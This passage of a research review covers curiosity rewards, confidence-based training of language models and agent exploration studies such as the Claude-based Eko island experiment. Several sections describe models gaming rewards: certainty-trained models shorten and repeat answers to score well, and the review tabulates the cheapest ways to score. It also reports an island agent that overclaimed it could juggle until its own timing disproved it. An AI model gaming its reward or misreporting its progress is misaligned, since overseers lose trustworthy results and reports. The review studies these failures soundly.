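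*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that formal verification can show that an invented concept is consistent with stated premises, but not that it matches a regularity in nature. To show that it does, the concept has to predict new observations and pass experimental tests.

### Beyond the designers' list

Whether any system has gone beyond the kinds of variable its designers supplied depends on how specific that list was.

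| System | What it can add | What its designers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Animal concepts | Eight columns and three pairs of features |
| *AXIOM* | Objects, types, motions and situations | Ten numbers per object and a cap on each part |
| Murphy | Mechanisms and hidden states | The general form of the models and, for glucose, six states at most |
| Courtis and colleagues | Types, properties and rules written as code | The available actions, and a method that assumes no randomness |

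The first two systems add new instances of kinds that their designers chose. The last two go further, because nobody gave Murphy's agent a variable for sensor delay or told Courtis and colleagues' agent which properties mattered in a game. A program can express any computable pattern, so the possible models of Courtis and colleagues' agent are in principle as varied as those of the knowledge-seeking agents that consider every computable world. In practice, the agent can test only the ideas that its language model generates.

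Insulin that lingers in the body and buttons that change nearby squares are new to the agent, but the language model draws these ideas from what people have written. None of these experiments required a kind of variable that people had never described, so they don't show whether a system could invent one.

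## Training language models to reduce uncertainty

Murphy's agent and the one from Courtis and colleagues both got their new variables from a language model, so their scope depends partly on what that model has learned. Researchers say that several ways of training language models reduce uncertainty, but they don't always mean the same thing by uncertainty. Prediction loss falls as a model gets better at predicting a given body of text. The entropy of a model's answers falls as it answers more consistently. Uncertainty about the world falls when a model seeks out informative data, which is the only one of the three cases where the model chooses what to learn about.

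Suppose a language model gives even odds that the machine in the machine room is the bright kind or the dark kind. Training it on a visitor's notes from that room would teach it the answer, and if it could enter the room, it could gather the evidence itself. Rewarding it for confidence might instead move it to 99% for "bright" without anyone having looked. The entropy of its answer would drop from 1 bit to 0.08, but it would still be right only half the time, and its average surprise on learning the truth would rise from 1 bit to 3.3.

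### Learning from a corpus that people chose

Language models first learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large collection of text. The loss is the average surprise:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log_2 q(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A language model's cross-entropy loss equals, on average, the entropy of the text plus the relative entropy between the text's true probabilities and the model's. Training can lower only the relative entropy.

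Training language models to predict text has probably widened the scope of world models more than any curiosity reward, because a model needs features for almost everything people write about to predict text well. But people supply the new material and decide what to leave out. Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* calls web crawling a "novelty pump" because nearly every new page contained something the model had not seen. Vedder's example of filtering is C4, a training corpus made by cutting 6.1 terabytes of crawled text to 750 gigabytes, mainly by removing repeated passages, cookie notices and other unwanted text.

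If a filter also removed every page about magnets, the loss would not reveal the gap, because it measures only predictions of the remaining text. In a 2025 blog post, Suwandi describes language models as having "pre-explored" the world through what people have already written. The forum post *You Can't Skip Exploration* contrasts taking in arbitrary data with deliberately seeking informative observations. A model that chose its own corpus only to lower its loss would not close this gap, because it could reach a loss of almost zero by reading blank pages, just as an agent could by staying in the sealed room.

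A language model can be trained on more than ordinary prose. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains one to predict how a computer terminal, a web page, a phone and four other software environments will respond to an agent's actions. Agents trained in this simulator, with situations designed to test them, performed better than agents trained only in the real environments. The language model's scope grew to cover how software responds to commands because the team chose to include those seven environments.

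### Intuitor and entropy minimisation

After this first stage, developers often use reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question and each answer gets a score. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score, usually divides by the spread of the scores, and adjusts the model to make the above-average answers more likely.

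Scoring normally requires someone to know the correct answer. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, which keeps the rest of GRPO but replaces the score with the model's confidence. The measure is self-certainty, the average relative entropy between a uniform distribution $U$ over all tokens and the model's prediction $\pi$ at each step of an answer $y$ to a question $x$:

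$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big[U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

With only two possible tokens, self-certainty is 0 when they are equally likely, 0.74 bits when one has a probability of 90%, and 2.33 bits when one has a probability of 99%. Self-certainty has no maximum, so a model that already gives one token nearly all the probability can keep increasing its reward by making the alternatives even less likely.

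Shivam Agarwal and colleagues proposed a more direct reward in the same year, the negative of the model's entropy:

$$r(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

Another version uses the log probability of the whole answer. Related methods have the model answer many times and treat the most common answer as correct.

The early results were surprisingly good. Intuitor roughly matched ordinary GRPO on mathematics benchmarks and, after training only on mathematics, beat it at writing code. Agarwal and colleagues reported that a seven-billion-parameter model trained only to reduce entropy did about as well as, or better than, one trained on 60,000 labelled examples.

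### How confidence can raise accuracy

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) explains these methods' gains by showing that rewards derived from a model's own outputs all push it towards a sharper version of its starting distribution, in which its existing preferences are stronger.

Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting policy, $\pi_0$. With a fixed reward $r(y)$, the best policy is then proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. If the reward is the starting policy's own log probability, $\log \pi_0(y)$, this becomes

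$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round of training squares the odds between any two answers. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and each round starts from the result of the last.

| Round | Chance of the favoured answer | Entropy, in bits | Chance of the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 0.97 | 40% |
| 1 | 69.2% | 0.89 | 30.8% |
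| 2 | 83.5% | 0.65 | 16.5% |
| 3 | 96.2% | 0.23 | 3.8% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.02 | 0.2% |

If the model favours the right answer on 70 questions out of 100 and a wrong one on the other 30, training raises its average accuracy from 54% to 70%. That helps anyone who needs a single answer. But the training did not depend on which answers were right, and the model now almost never gives the correct answer on the other 30 questions.

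The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives two conditions for entropy minimisation to help. The starting model must already assign useful probability to good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the questions at hand. Both conditions depend on what the model learned earlier.

The reward is calculated from the model's own outputs, so it can't provide information about the world that the model lacks. The training therefore doesn't widen the model's coverage or add evidence for its beliefs. It can still help the model use what it knows, much as someone can work out a proof without new facts.

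### Why the gains later disappear

Accuracy rises and then levels off in the table, but it rose and then fell with every method of this type that He and colleagues tested. The timing of the collapse depended more on the model's starting knowledge than on the engineering choices.

One reason is that a model can easily become more confident without answering better. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) followed several certainty rewards over 100 training steps and compared them with GRPO.

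| Measure | Early in training | Certainty rewards, step 100 | GRPO, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length, in tokens | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Entropy of responses | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6–36.2 | 24.5 |
| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2–5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

Shorter answers scored as more certain regardless of the problem's difficulty, so the models stopped producing the long reasoning that hard problems need. They also repeated themselves, because a phrase the model has just written is easy to predict. According to the study, certainty is a useful signal early on but cannot sustain training.

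A second reason is that a network answers all its questions with the same parameters. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reproduced the collapse in small networks and traced it to a shared direction, a change to the network that pushes its answers to many questions the same way. An architecture that lacked such a direction did not collapse when trained without labels, even when it started out highly uncertain. Restoring some of the sharing brought the collapse back, and with enough sharing nearly every run collapsed. In the ordinary network, a larger set of questions made collapse more likely.

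This fits an otherwise odd finding from He and colleagues, who report that confidence training is safe on small, specialised sets of questions, even if the model's initial preferences are all wrong. They recommend it for adapting a model to a particular test, and suggest using the number of training steps before collapse as a low-compute indicator of how much the model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning.

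*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* tested the natural remedy, an entropy bonus that rewards variety in the answers pooled across all questions. The bonus prevented the collapse but not the loss of accuracy, since varied answers can still be wrong.

The problem also occurs in tasks without one correct answer, such as creative writing. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) reports that confidence rewards push models towards common, formulaic phrasing, and proposes a correction. Since a story has no single right version for the model to converge on, the loss of variety is itself harmful.

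### Entropy collapse with a reliable grader

Rewarding correct answers can also reduce a model's entropy. When an answer that is already likely is correct, the update makes it even more likely. Ganqu Cui and colleagues showed in 2025 that entropy falls fastest when a model's most likely choices also earn above-average rewards. As alternatives become rare, the model stops sampling them, so training can't reinforce one that is better.

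The same group fitted a simple relation between a model's score, $R$, and its entropy, $H$, during training without measures to preserve entropy:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and data, and $H$ is in nats. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.7$, for example, the score rises from 43% to 54% as entropy falls from 1 to 0.5. Lowering entropy from 0.1 to 0 adds only about one percentage point. On this account, the score improves only as entropy falls, so it stops improving at $b - a$, or 60%, when entropy reaches zero.

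The relation describes a particular kind of training run and doesn't mean that lowering entropy raises scores. In the code-reasoning study, for example, the certainty methods had by far the lowest entropy but didn't solve problems better. Token entropy is also a crude measure of exploration, because a model that phrases one solution in a hundred ways has high entropy even though all its outputs express the same idea.

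*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes several methods that use entropy alongside a separate check on correctness. Some restrict the updates that would reduce entropy most, some concentrate training on tokens where the model's predictions were uncertain, and some weight questions by how much the answers differ in meaning. These methods keep the model trying alternatives for longer, but it still works only on the questions people give it.

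### Does reinforcement learning narrow the range of solutions?

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with rewards for correct answers solved more problems on the first attempt than their starting models did, but the starting models solved more when given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made existing solutions easier to reach but had not produced new ones, and had lost some old ones.

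The earlier example of 100 questions shows how both results can be true. Before sharpening, the model is right 54% of the time with one attempt and finds the right answer to 99% of questions within eight attempts. After four rounds of sharpening, both figures are about 70%. The extra attempts are then nearly useless because they all give the same answer.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA disputed the conclusion later that year. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks and limited how far it could drift from a reference point, which they periodically reset. Their model solved some problems that the starting model failed on no matter how many attempts it had. Others questioned the measure, because a model given hundreds of attempts at a problem with a numerical answer can reach that answer by faulty reasoning. Xumeng Wen and colleagues found that the trained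 models did better than the starting models when the reasoning also had to be correct.

The 2026 evidence points to narrowing mainly in models trained with confidence rewards. He et al. say these rewards amplify a model's existing preferences rather than help it discover new knowledge. They also tested self-verification rewards on problems where checking a solution is easier than finding one, and saw steady improvement without the collapse. In the code-reasoning study, models trained with GRPO kept most of their entropy over the 100 steps in which those trained with certainty methods lost theirs. Training with a reliable grader therefore seems to reduce variety often, but not inevitably.

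The grader matters for a world model because its verdicts are data. A verdict provides up to 1 bit of information when the model is unsure whether its answer was right, and almost none when it is nearly certain. A majority vote among the model's own answers resembles a grader's verdict but adds no information about the world.

A model's range of solutions is also distinct from the scope of its world model. A model that always solves a problem by algebra may still represent the geometry it no longer uses, and counting its solutions wouldn't reveal this. The dispute is about how models solve problems, which is only indirect evidence of what they represent.

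### Curiosity bonuses for reasoning models

Since 2025 researchers have adapted the older curiosity rewards to reasoning. Runpeng Dai and colleagues gave a model one bonus for answers it had considered unlikely and another when several estimates of an answer's value disagreed. The first bonus favours variety among correct answers and penalises confident mistakes. They reported a gain of about three points on competition mathematics problems. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes EVOL-RL, a method that needs no answer key. The method selects answers by majority vote and rewards those that differ in meaning from the rest, to counteract the loss of variety that rewarding confidence alone would cause.

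These bonuses apply prediction error, ensemble disagreement and novelty to the model's own answers, which makes it search more widely among its possible solutions to a fixed list of problems. Any new information comes from the grader, which EVOL-RL doesn't have.

Other systems also let a model choose the problems. In several reviewed by He and colleagues, one model proposes tasks and another tries to solve them. R-Zero gives the proposer the most reward when the solver is about 50% sure of its answer, with penalties for repetition. This can reward questions at the edge of the solver's ability, but "Will this coin land heads?" would also get full marks every time. CPMobius rewards the proposer for changes in the solver's performance, which is closer to rewarding learning progress, so the coin question would get nothing. Neither method gives the models information from outside the pair, except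 through whatever checks the answers.

### Choosing which questions to ask

Seeking data about the world is a different skill from answering well. *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models seek data using hidden automata, simple machines that move between a fixed number of states as they read a string of symbols and then accept or reject the string. A model could ask whether the machine accepted a given string, or propose a complete machine and ask whether it was correct. A question about one string yields at most 1 bit, so the choice of string matters a lot.

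Performance fell sharply as the number of states in the automata grew. Models trained to reason did much better than others, but they still planned their questions poorly, failed to combine earlier answers and formed bad hypotheses. Classic algorithms for the task were far more reliable and needed fewer questions. A language model can easily describe these automata, so the weakness was in gathering and using evidence.

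Zheng (2026), in *Learning to Explore Through Information-Directed Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*, argues that agents need to learn which information-gathering strategies work, as well as facts about their current task. Training that rewards only task success can discourage this, since an informative step may not earn a reward immediately. A perfect planner would take such steps anyway, as the three-lever game showed, but a trained model may be far from perfect.

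### In-context curiosity

Measuring information gain or learning progress requires comparing a model before and after it learns from an observation. With neural networks, this usually means retraining at every step. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) ask whether in-context learning could replace the retraining. A model that learns in context adjusts its predictions to the examples in its input without changing its parameters. One can measure how much it learned from an observation by removing that observation from the input and checking how much worse the predictions become.

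They begin by training a sequence model on records from many environments, with actions chosen at random, and then freeze it. They train a separate policy to collect data. For an observation $s_t$ in a record of length $T$, the policy's reward is the total improvement in the frozen model's later predictions:

$$r_t^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T} \big[\log \rho(s_{t'} \mid h_{t'}) - \log \rho(s_{t'} \mid h_{t'\setminus t})\big]$$

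Here $\rho$ is the frozen model's prediction, $h_{t'}$ is the history up to that point, and $h_{t'\setminus t}$ is the same history with $s_t$ hidden.

In the machine room, the first look has a true information gain of 0.531 bits. If one more look follows, this reward averages 0.320 bits. With three more it averages 0.471 bits, and it approaches 0.531 as the record gets longer. The reward falls short because later looks would have revealed some of the same information anyway. Elmoznino and colleagues compare it with a form of learning progress, which measures how much better the model would predict the same observation after seeing it once. That reward is 0.714 bits, which is too high. In the coin room both rewards are zero.

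They prove that the true information gain lies between these two rewards whenever the result of an action depends on the environment's hidden rules but not on its current state. Many experiments meet this condition because a scientist can often run each trial afresh.

In environments where each state affects the next, they prove that no reward built from finitely many of the frozen model's predictions equals the information gain in every case. For any such reward, they construct two environments that give it the same average value but differ in how much there is to learn. For example, $r^{\text{sum}}$ can reward an agent that has nothing left to learn. Suppose a light keeps its current state with probability 0.9 at each step, and the agent knows this rule perfectly. Seeing the light now helps predict the light a moment later, so the agent would earn an average of 0.21 bits at every step while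 learning nothing about the rule. The form of learning progress they study has a different problem in these environments, because computing it requires access to the model's beliefs about the rules as well as its predictions.

The experiments covered three settings of the simpler kind. In one, the policy chose where to measure an unknown function, and the noise varied in a checkerboard pattern. Policies trained on $r^{\text{sum}}$ or on learning progress did as well as one trained directly on the accuracy of the final predictions. A policy trained on surprise sought out the noisy squares, and its data became less useful as its reward rose.

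The other two settings were Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden colour code, and Alchemy, in which the policy works out how potions change stones. Without noise, the surprise reward did about as well as the others in Mastermind and was among the best in Alchemy. The researchers then randomised the effects of one colour in Mastermind and one type of stone in Alchemy. With this noise, the policy rewarded for surprise did worse than choosing at random. The other two policies still did well in Mastermind, and $r^{\text{sum}}$ did best in Alchemy.

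This is good evidence that a sequence model can supply a curiosity reward without retraining, under the stated conditions. Extending the method to large language models is harder. Elmoznino and colleagues note that these models' predictions often don't match those of an ideal Bayesian learner, that learning from context slows as the context grows, and that a model trained on random actions may predict badly when a curious policy reaches unusual situations. The model's hypotheses also come from the first stage of training. A frozen model that has seen only functions or colour codes can reward the policy for learning about the next function or code, but the method has no way to add new kinds of hypotheses.

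### Experience that a model found for itself

A few systems let a language model look for its own data or questions. AutoDiscovery, from Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, is given a dataset but no research question. It writes hypotheses, runs experiments in code, interprets the statistics and uses the results to form further hypotheses. It chooses its own questions, but it can only test them with the variables already recorded in the dataset.

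In November 2026, Induction Labs let a model choose what to explore in a computer terminal. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026), the method, called intrinsic discovery, reached up to five times more diverse states. The company then trained a world model of the terminal on this experience, with no human-supervised data in that stage. The resulting model beat GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on a held-out benchmark.

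IBTimes UK calls the benchmark AgentWorldBench-Terminal-V2. The original AgentWorldBench, from *Qwen-AgentWorld*, uses five dimensions to grade how faithfully a model simulates an environment. If the new version works the same way, the result measures how well a model predicts what a terminal will do, not how well it completes tasks in one. That would make the result more relevant to world models, because it would suggest that data a model finds for itself can train good predictions.

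The fivefold figure is evidence of wider coverage, provided the diversity measure counts differences that matter. A measure that treated every new string as a new state would also count random text. Better simulation on held-out cases makes this less likely to be a problem, because random text wouldn't teach a model how commands work. Neither result shows that the model's scope grew, since it may have learned about commands and side effects it had never represented or only improved its estimates of ones it already knew from text. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol can't show which happened, and it also compares a model trained for terminals with a general one.

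### Reading the training objective

A method's name is a poor guide to which uncertainty it reduces. RLP, as He and colleagues describe it, rewards a model for the "information gain" its reasoning provides about the next token. The text is fixed in advance, so RLP is a way to lower prediction loss. Intuitor's reward is called "intrinsic" but has nothing to do with exploring. An "entropy bonus" rewards a model for being less certain of its answers, whether or not it learns anything.

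A more reliable test is to imagine that some fact about the world, such as the machine's setting, were different and ask whether anything the model receives in training would change. With confidence rewards, nothing would. With a corpus, the text might change, but the model could not have influenced whether it included the relevant page. If the model's actions do determine which data it receives, we still need to ask whether the reward increases with what the model learns from those data or only with success at a task.

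| What training reduces | What the objective contains | Who chooses the data | Cheapest way to score well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | Probability of given text or observations | People | Predict easy text, if the model could choose it |
| Entropy of its own answers | The model's own probabilities, or agreement among its answers | People choose the questions, and the model writes the answers | Short, repetitive or identical answers |
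| Uncertainty about the world | Improvement in beliefs or predictions after an observation the model chose | The model, within the environment it has | Depends on the estimate, such as watching a slowly changing light under $r^{\text{sum}}$ |

Reinforcement learning with correct answers doesn't fit neatly into any row. The grader supplies real information, and entropy usually falls during training, but the objective is to get answers right. The model may learn to investigate when that helps it succeed, for instance by reading a file before editing it. Once it can do the task, training doesn't reward further investigation.

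## Checking whether an agent's model has widened

We can work out from an agent's reward what training pushes it to do. To find out whether its model has widened, we have to measure what it visited, what it can predict and what it can now represent. Researchers have several methods for this, and each can give misleading results.

### Four measurements

A common measure of coverage is the entropy of the states an agent visits, calculated from the share of time it spends in each. An agent that divides its time equally among the coin, machine and sealed rooms scores 1.58 bits, the most that three states allow. An agent that never leaves the coin room scores 0. But if the researcher counts "coin room, light" and "coin room, dark" as separate states, and splits the machine room the same way, an agent that stays in the coin room scores 1 bit and one that stays in the machine room scores about 0.47.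 The score depends on the list of states, and noise raises it when the list is badly chosen.

Mantiuk and colleagues ran into both difficulties when they replaced their simple grid agent with DreamerV3, which learned to describe each situation from images. In a grid where walls moved at random, the agent rewarded for information gain saw very varied images but rarely reached the goal, because it kept watching the walls. Its reward measured how much each image changed its description of the current situation, and the walls' random movements changed that description without teaching the agent anything. The agent rewarded for novelty saw less variety than any other agent, because its descriptions of familiar places kept shifting slightly, so those places counted as new.

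Testing an agent's predictions in situations it did not train on measures how accurate its estimates are. To interpret the result, a researcher needs to know how much noise there is. An average surprise of 1 bit is the best possible score in the coin room, but in the machine room an agent that knew the setting would average 0.47 bits. A good test also includes places the agent avoided. An agent that has only been in the coin and sealed rooms will predict new visits to them as well as anyone could, so only a test in the machine room would reveal what it has missed.

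In a transfer test, an agent explores without a task and then attempts tasks it never practised. Mantiuk and colleagues trained agents on intrinsic rewards alone and then gave them a task reward in grids with new layouts. Agents trained on novelty or information gain did better in predictable grids, while agents rewarded for control over their surroundings did better in random ones. The ranking of the rewards therefore depends on the tasks a researcher picks. An agent may also succeed because it knew enough before it explored, or because it learns what it needs during the test, so the result means little without a comparison agent that did not explore.

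Scope is the hardest to test. Researchers can look for two situations that the agent's old variables describe identically but that turn out differently, such as handling two blocks that look the same, only one of which is magnetic. An agent that has handled both blocks and now correctly predicts which will attract a nail must be representing something new. With a neural network, researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to read the new variable from the network's internal activity. However, a probe can find information that the network never uses or that was there before it explored. The evidence is stronger if researchers compare the network before and after exploration, then remove the variable and check that the network loses the corresponding ability.

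### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much influence an agent has over what happens next. For a state $s$, with action $A$ and next state $S'$, it is

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(S'; A \mid s)$$

Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that the agent's choice of action could carry about the next state, across all the ways the agent could distribute its choices. A light switch that always works gives 1 bit of empowerment, one that works nine times in ten gives 0.53 bits, and a disconnected one gives none. Four doors give 2 bits if each leads to a different room and none if they all lead to the same room.

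Unlike information gain, empowerment doesn't fade as the agent learns. The reliable switch still gives 1 bit after a thousand uses, so an agent rewarded for empowerment can stop exploring once it finds a place where it has control. In Mantiuk and colleagues' first set of simulations, the agent rewarded for empowerment never left its starting state. The DreamerV3 version explored the room it started in but never got through the narrow exit. In grids with random movement, however, the empowerment-rewarded agent kept roaming because it had to keep moving to stay in control.

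Combining the empowerment and information-gain rewards worked better in some respects than using either alone. The simple grid agent with the combined reward explored most of its world while avoiding the slippery ice that could slide it into lava. The agent with only the information-gain reward found more states but died more often.

### Adults, children and agents in Crafter

*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared people and artificial agents in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. Players find food and water, collect materials, make tools and fight monsters. Some achievements depend on others. For example, a player needs wood to make the pickaxe that mines coal. When a player dies, the game starts again on a new map.

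The researchers analysed data from 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults, who played for up to 20 minutes with no stated goal or visible score. The children took over 1,300 actions on average and the adults over 2,700. The team also trained three types of agent, with 13 copies of each and a million steps per copy:

- NovelD earned a reward for crossing from familiar to unfamiliar situations, as judged by random network distillation.
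- APT earned a reward based on the entropy of the states it visited.
- A comparison agent earned a reward for reaching the game's achievements.

Adults scored higher than both curious agents on every measure of exploration. Children did about as well as NovelD but covered more of the map. An earlier version of the study, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), found that the agents needed over 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar scores. People already knew about trees, tools and hunger, while the agents started from scratch, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from motivation.

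The researchers then calculated state entropy, information gain and total empowerment for each player. The table shows which of these measures rose with players' achievement scores.

| | State entropy | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Children | Yes | No | Yes |

The result for information gain is the least secure. *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?*, a 2023 workshop paper on the project, reported a significant correlation for people, but the correlation was not significant in the 2025 version and was significant only for adults in the published study. The measure is also closer to a visit count than to strict information gain. It sums $\log(1+N)$, where $N$ is the number of times a player has tried an action in a state, so a player can score well by trying many useless actions. Children matched adults on this measure while achieving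 less, and Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children had a poorer sense of which actions were likely to work.

The correlations with entropy and empowerment result partly from how the researchers defined a state. They defined it by what the player was facing, what the player was carrying and any improvement in the player's condition. A player who makes a pickaxe is carrying something new and so enters new states, which can raise both measures as well as the achievement score. The correlations therefore don't establish that people were trying to raise either measure.

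APT's result shows how much the definition of a state matters. APT was trained to increase entropy, yet it had the lowest entropy of the three trained types. The researchers think this is probably because APT used a much more detailed description of the game than they used to score it, and sought variation that had little to do with what a player can control.

### Why one curve flattened and the other rose

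State entropy rose quickly and then levelled off in every group, while total empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that seeking varied states may be most useful early on, and that empowerment gives a better signal once a player has seen most states but can still learn to influence them. They didn't test this by training an agent to seek empowerment, because the calculation would have taken too much computing power.

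Their calculation of the two measures could produce much of the same pattern. They summed empowerment over all states, treating states with no data as giving almost no control. Suppose a player discovers new states at a constant rate, visits them equally often and has half a bit of control in each.

| States discovered | State entropy, in bits | Total empowerment, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 | 50 |
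| 200 | 7.6 | 100 |
| 400 | 8.6 | 200 |
| 800 | 9.6 | 400 |

Each doubling of the number of states adds only 1 bit of entropy but doubles total empowerment. When a player explores at a steady pace and the control available in each state never changes, entropy flattens over time while total empowerment climbs in a straight line. This would also explain why total empowerment rose more steeply among players with high entropy. A plateau in state entropy is therefore weak evidence that exploration has stopped. It would help to plot the number of new states per hundred steps and the average empowerment per state.

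Small samples can also make control look greater than it is. If a player presses two disconnected buttons once each in the coin room, there is an even chance that the light will come on after one press and not the other. In that case, empowerment calculated directly from the two presses would be 1 bit, though the player has no control.

Achievements are a more direct record of progress. In the 2025 version, players often unlocked them very quickly for the first 500 steps, or about 100 seconds, and then more slowly but steadily. Many children quit early, including some who were making rapid progress. They had plenty left to discover, but they were playing in a museum and may have wanted to do something else.

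### What people choose to learn

Other experiments test more directly what people are curious about. In 2021 Alexandr Ten and colleagues let people choose freely among learning activities. People used their sense of how well they were doing to avoid easy activities, but the models that best predicted their choices also included learning progress. Poli, Meyer and colleagues had 102 four-year-olds play a touchscreen game in which they guessed where characters were hiding. The children could switch characters whenever they liked, and tended to choose ones that were newer to them and offered more learning progress. Those who were more interested in learning progress learned better.

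This is better evidence of motivation than the Crafter correlations, because the researchers could compare what each option offered with what people chose. The experiments show that learning progress influences which activity a person picks. But people chose from a short list that someone else had written, so the experiments can't show whether learning progress would lead someone to look for an activity that isn't on the list.

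Control may guide people's learning too. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) found in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* that children and adults use control as a clue to causal structure. In Crafter, children who more often voiced goals to themselves, such as wanting to mine something, reached more achievements. The correlation was strong (0.80), but the analysis included only ten children, and those keener to explore may have talked about it more.

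An agent can reach the correct answer without exploring well. Precup (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, compared adults with language models on a task in which they tested objects to find out which ones, alone or in combination, had an effect. Some models came close to human accuracy but often explored less efficiently. Anyone comparing agents should therefore record how many tests each one needed, as well as its accuracy.

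### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues studied what a capable agent does when nobody gives it a task. Their agent, Eko, was Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7 and connected to a body on a simulated island. The island had raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko received a text description of every object and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things.

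Thirteen copies of the agent each spent 30 hours on the island. Every hour, the researchers restored the island to its original state and cleared each copy's working context. Only the copy's files survived, including a log of events and notes on what it had learned.

The agents stacked towers, climbed, drew pictures with cubes, and invented versions of basketball and bowling. Eight reached the top of the Spire, the island's highest point, one in its second hour and another only in its thirtieth. Nearly all discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produces extra cubes, a rule the researchers had hidden for them to find. Six found that an object thrown mid-jump gains the speed of the jump and goes much higher. The researchers didn't know their simulator allowed this, because another AI system had added the rule while writing the code.

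Some agents also spent time doing nothing. When prompted to continue, they replied with only a single dot, often describing this as a rest. *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026) describes an agent that built a memorial after losing several objects in the sea, walked around it, and stood in the middle for the rest of the session.

The agents' later activity was often varied but added little to their knowledge of the island. One agent drew a different figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat. Another spent most of the second half of its run making patterns and constellations from the same few objects. Once an agent can place cubes accurately, it learns little more from drawing a sailboat than it did from drawing an anchor, so researchers counting different drawings would see steady novelty even when the agent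 was learning little.

Cloos and colleagues' own count of activities has the opposite limitation. They had a language model label each period with an activity from a fixed list of 25, so the count had to level off whatever the agents did.

### What the experienced agents could do

To test for learning, the researchers gave the 13 experienced agents and 13 new ones four goals, with an hour and a fresh copy of the island for each. The two groups used the same language model and differed only in their notes.

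| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build many five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two, and the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two, and the best built 6 |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar heights, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar heights, and all built higher than 4 blocks |

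Twelve cubes are enough for only two towers, so an agent that builds three for the first goal must have learned to make more cubes with the rock. A comparison group matters because an agent can also learn this during its test hour, as at least one of the new agents did.

The researchers then deleted single pieces of knowledge from three agents' notes and tested each version five times per goal. Without any mention of the rock trick, one agent built two towers on average instead of six, and its other scores didn't change. After losing its notes on mid-jump throws, another took 19 minutes instead of one to throw a block onto the Spire. A third got better at building tall towers, because the deleted note contained the false claim that throwing blocks into place was more reliable than placing them.

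These edits are the most direct evidence of wider scope in the studies here. The notes contained a rule about the island that the agent hadn't started with. The agent used the rule for a goal it had never practised, and lost that ability when the rule was removed. However, Opus 4.7 already had general concepts of speed and impact from its training. The agents widened their models of this island, which is a smaller step than acquiring a kind of concept that the language model lacked.

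The notes can also stop a model from widening. One agent recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and advised its future self not to waste time on it. It never got onto a platform, although the other twelve learned to climb by jumping. The belief kept the agent from the evidence that would have corrected it, as happens when an agent wrongly considers a sensor unreliable.

An agent's own reports of its progress also need checking. One agent recorded that it could juggle two blocks and built a monument to mark this. It then timed 50 cycles and found that they took 2.4 seconds in total, less than a single throw takes to go up and come down. It realised that it had mostly been grabbing the blocks again just after letting go.

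### Persona, prompts and notes

The main runs included a file describing Eko as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. This could have explained the agents' behaviour, so the researchers ran five more agents without the file and with a much shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6 had the full persona but engaged in far fewer kinds of activity. The persona therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for wide-ranging activity, although changing the model also meant changing the coding assistant it ran in.

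The five agents without the persona still received note templates with instructions to record techniques, label hypotheses and state what would refute them. These instructions encourage an agent to investigate, and the study doesn't include a run without them.

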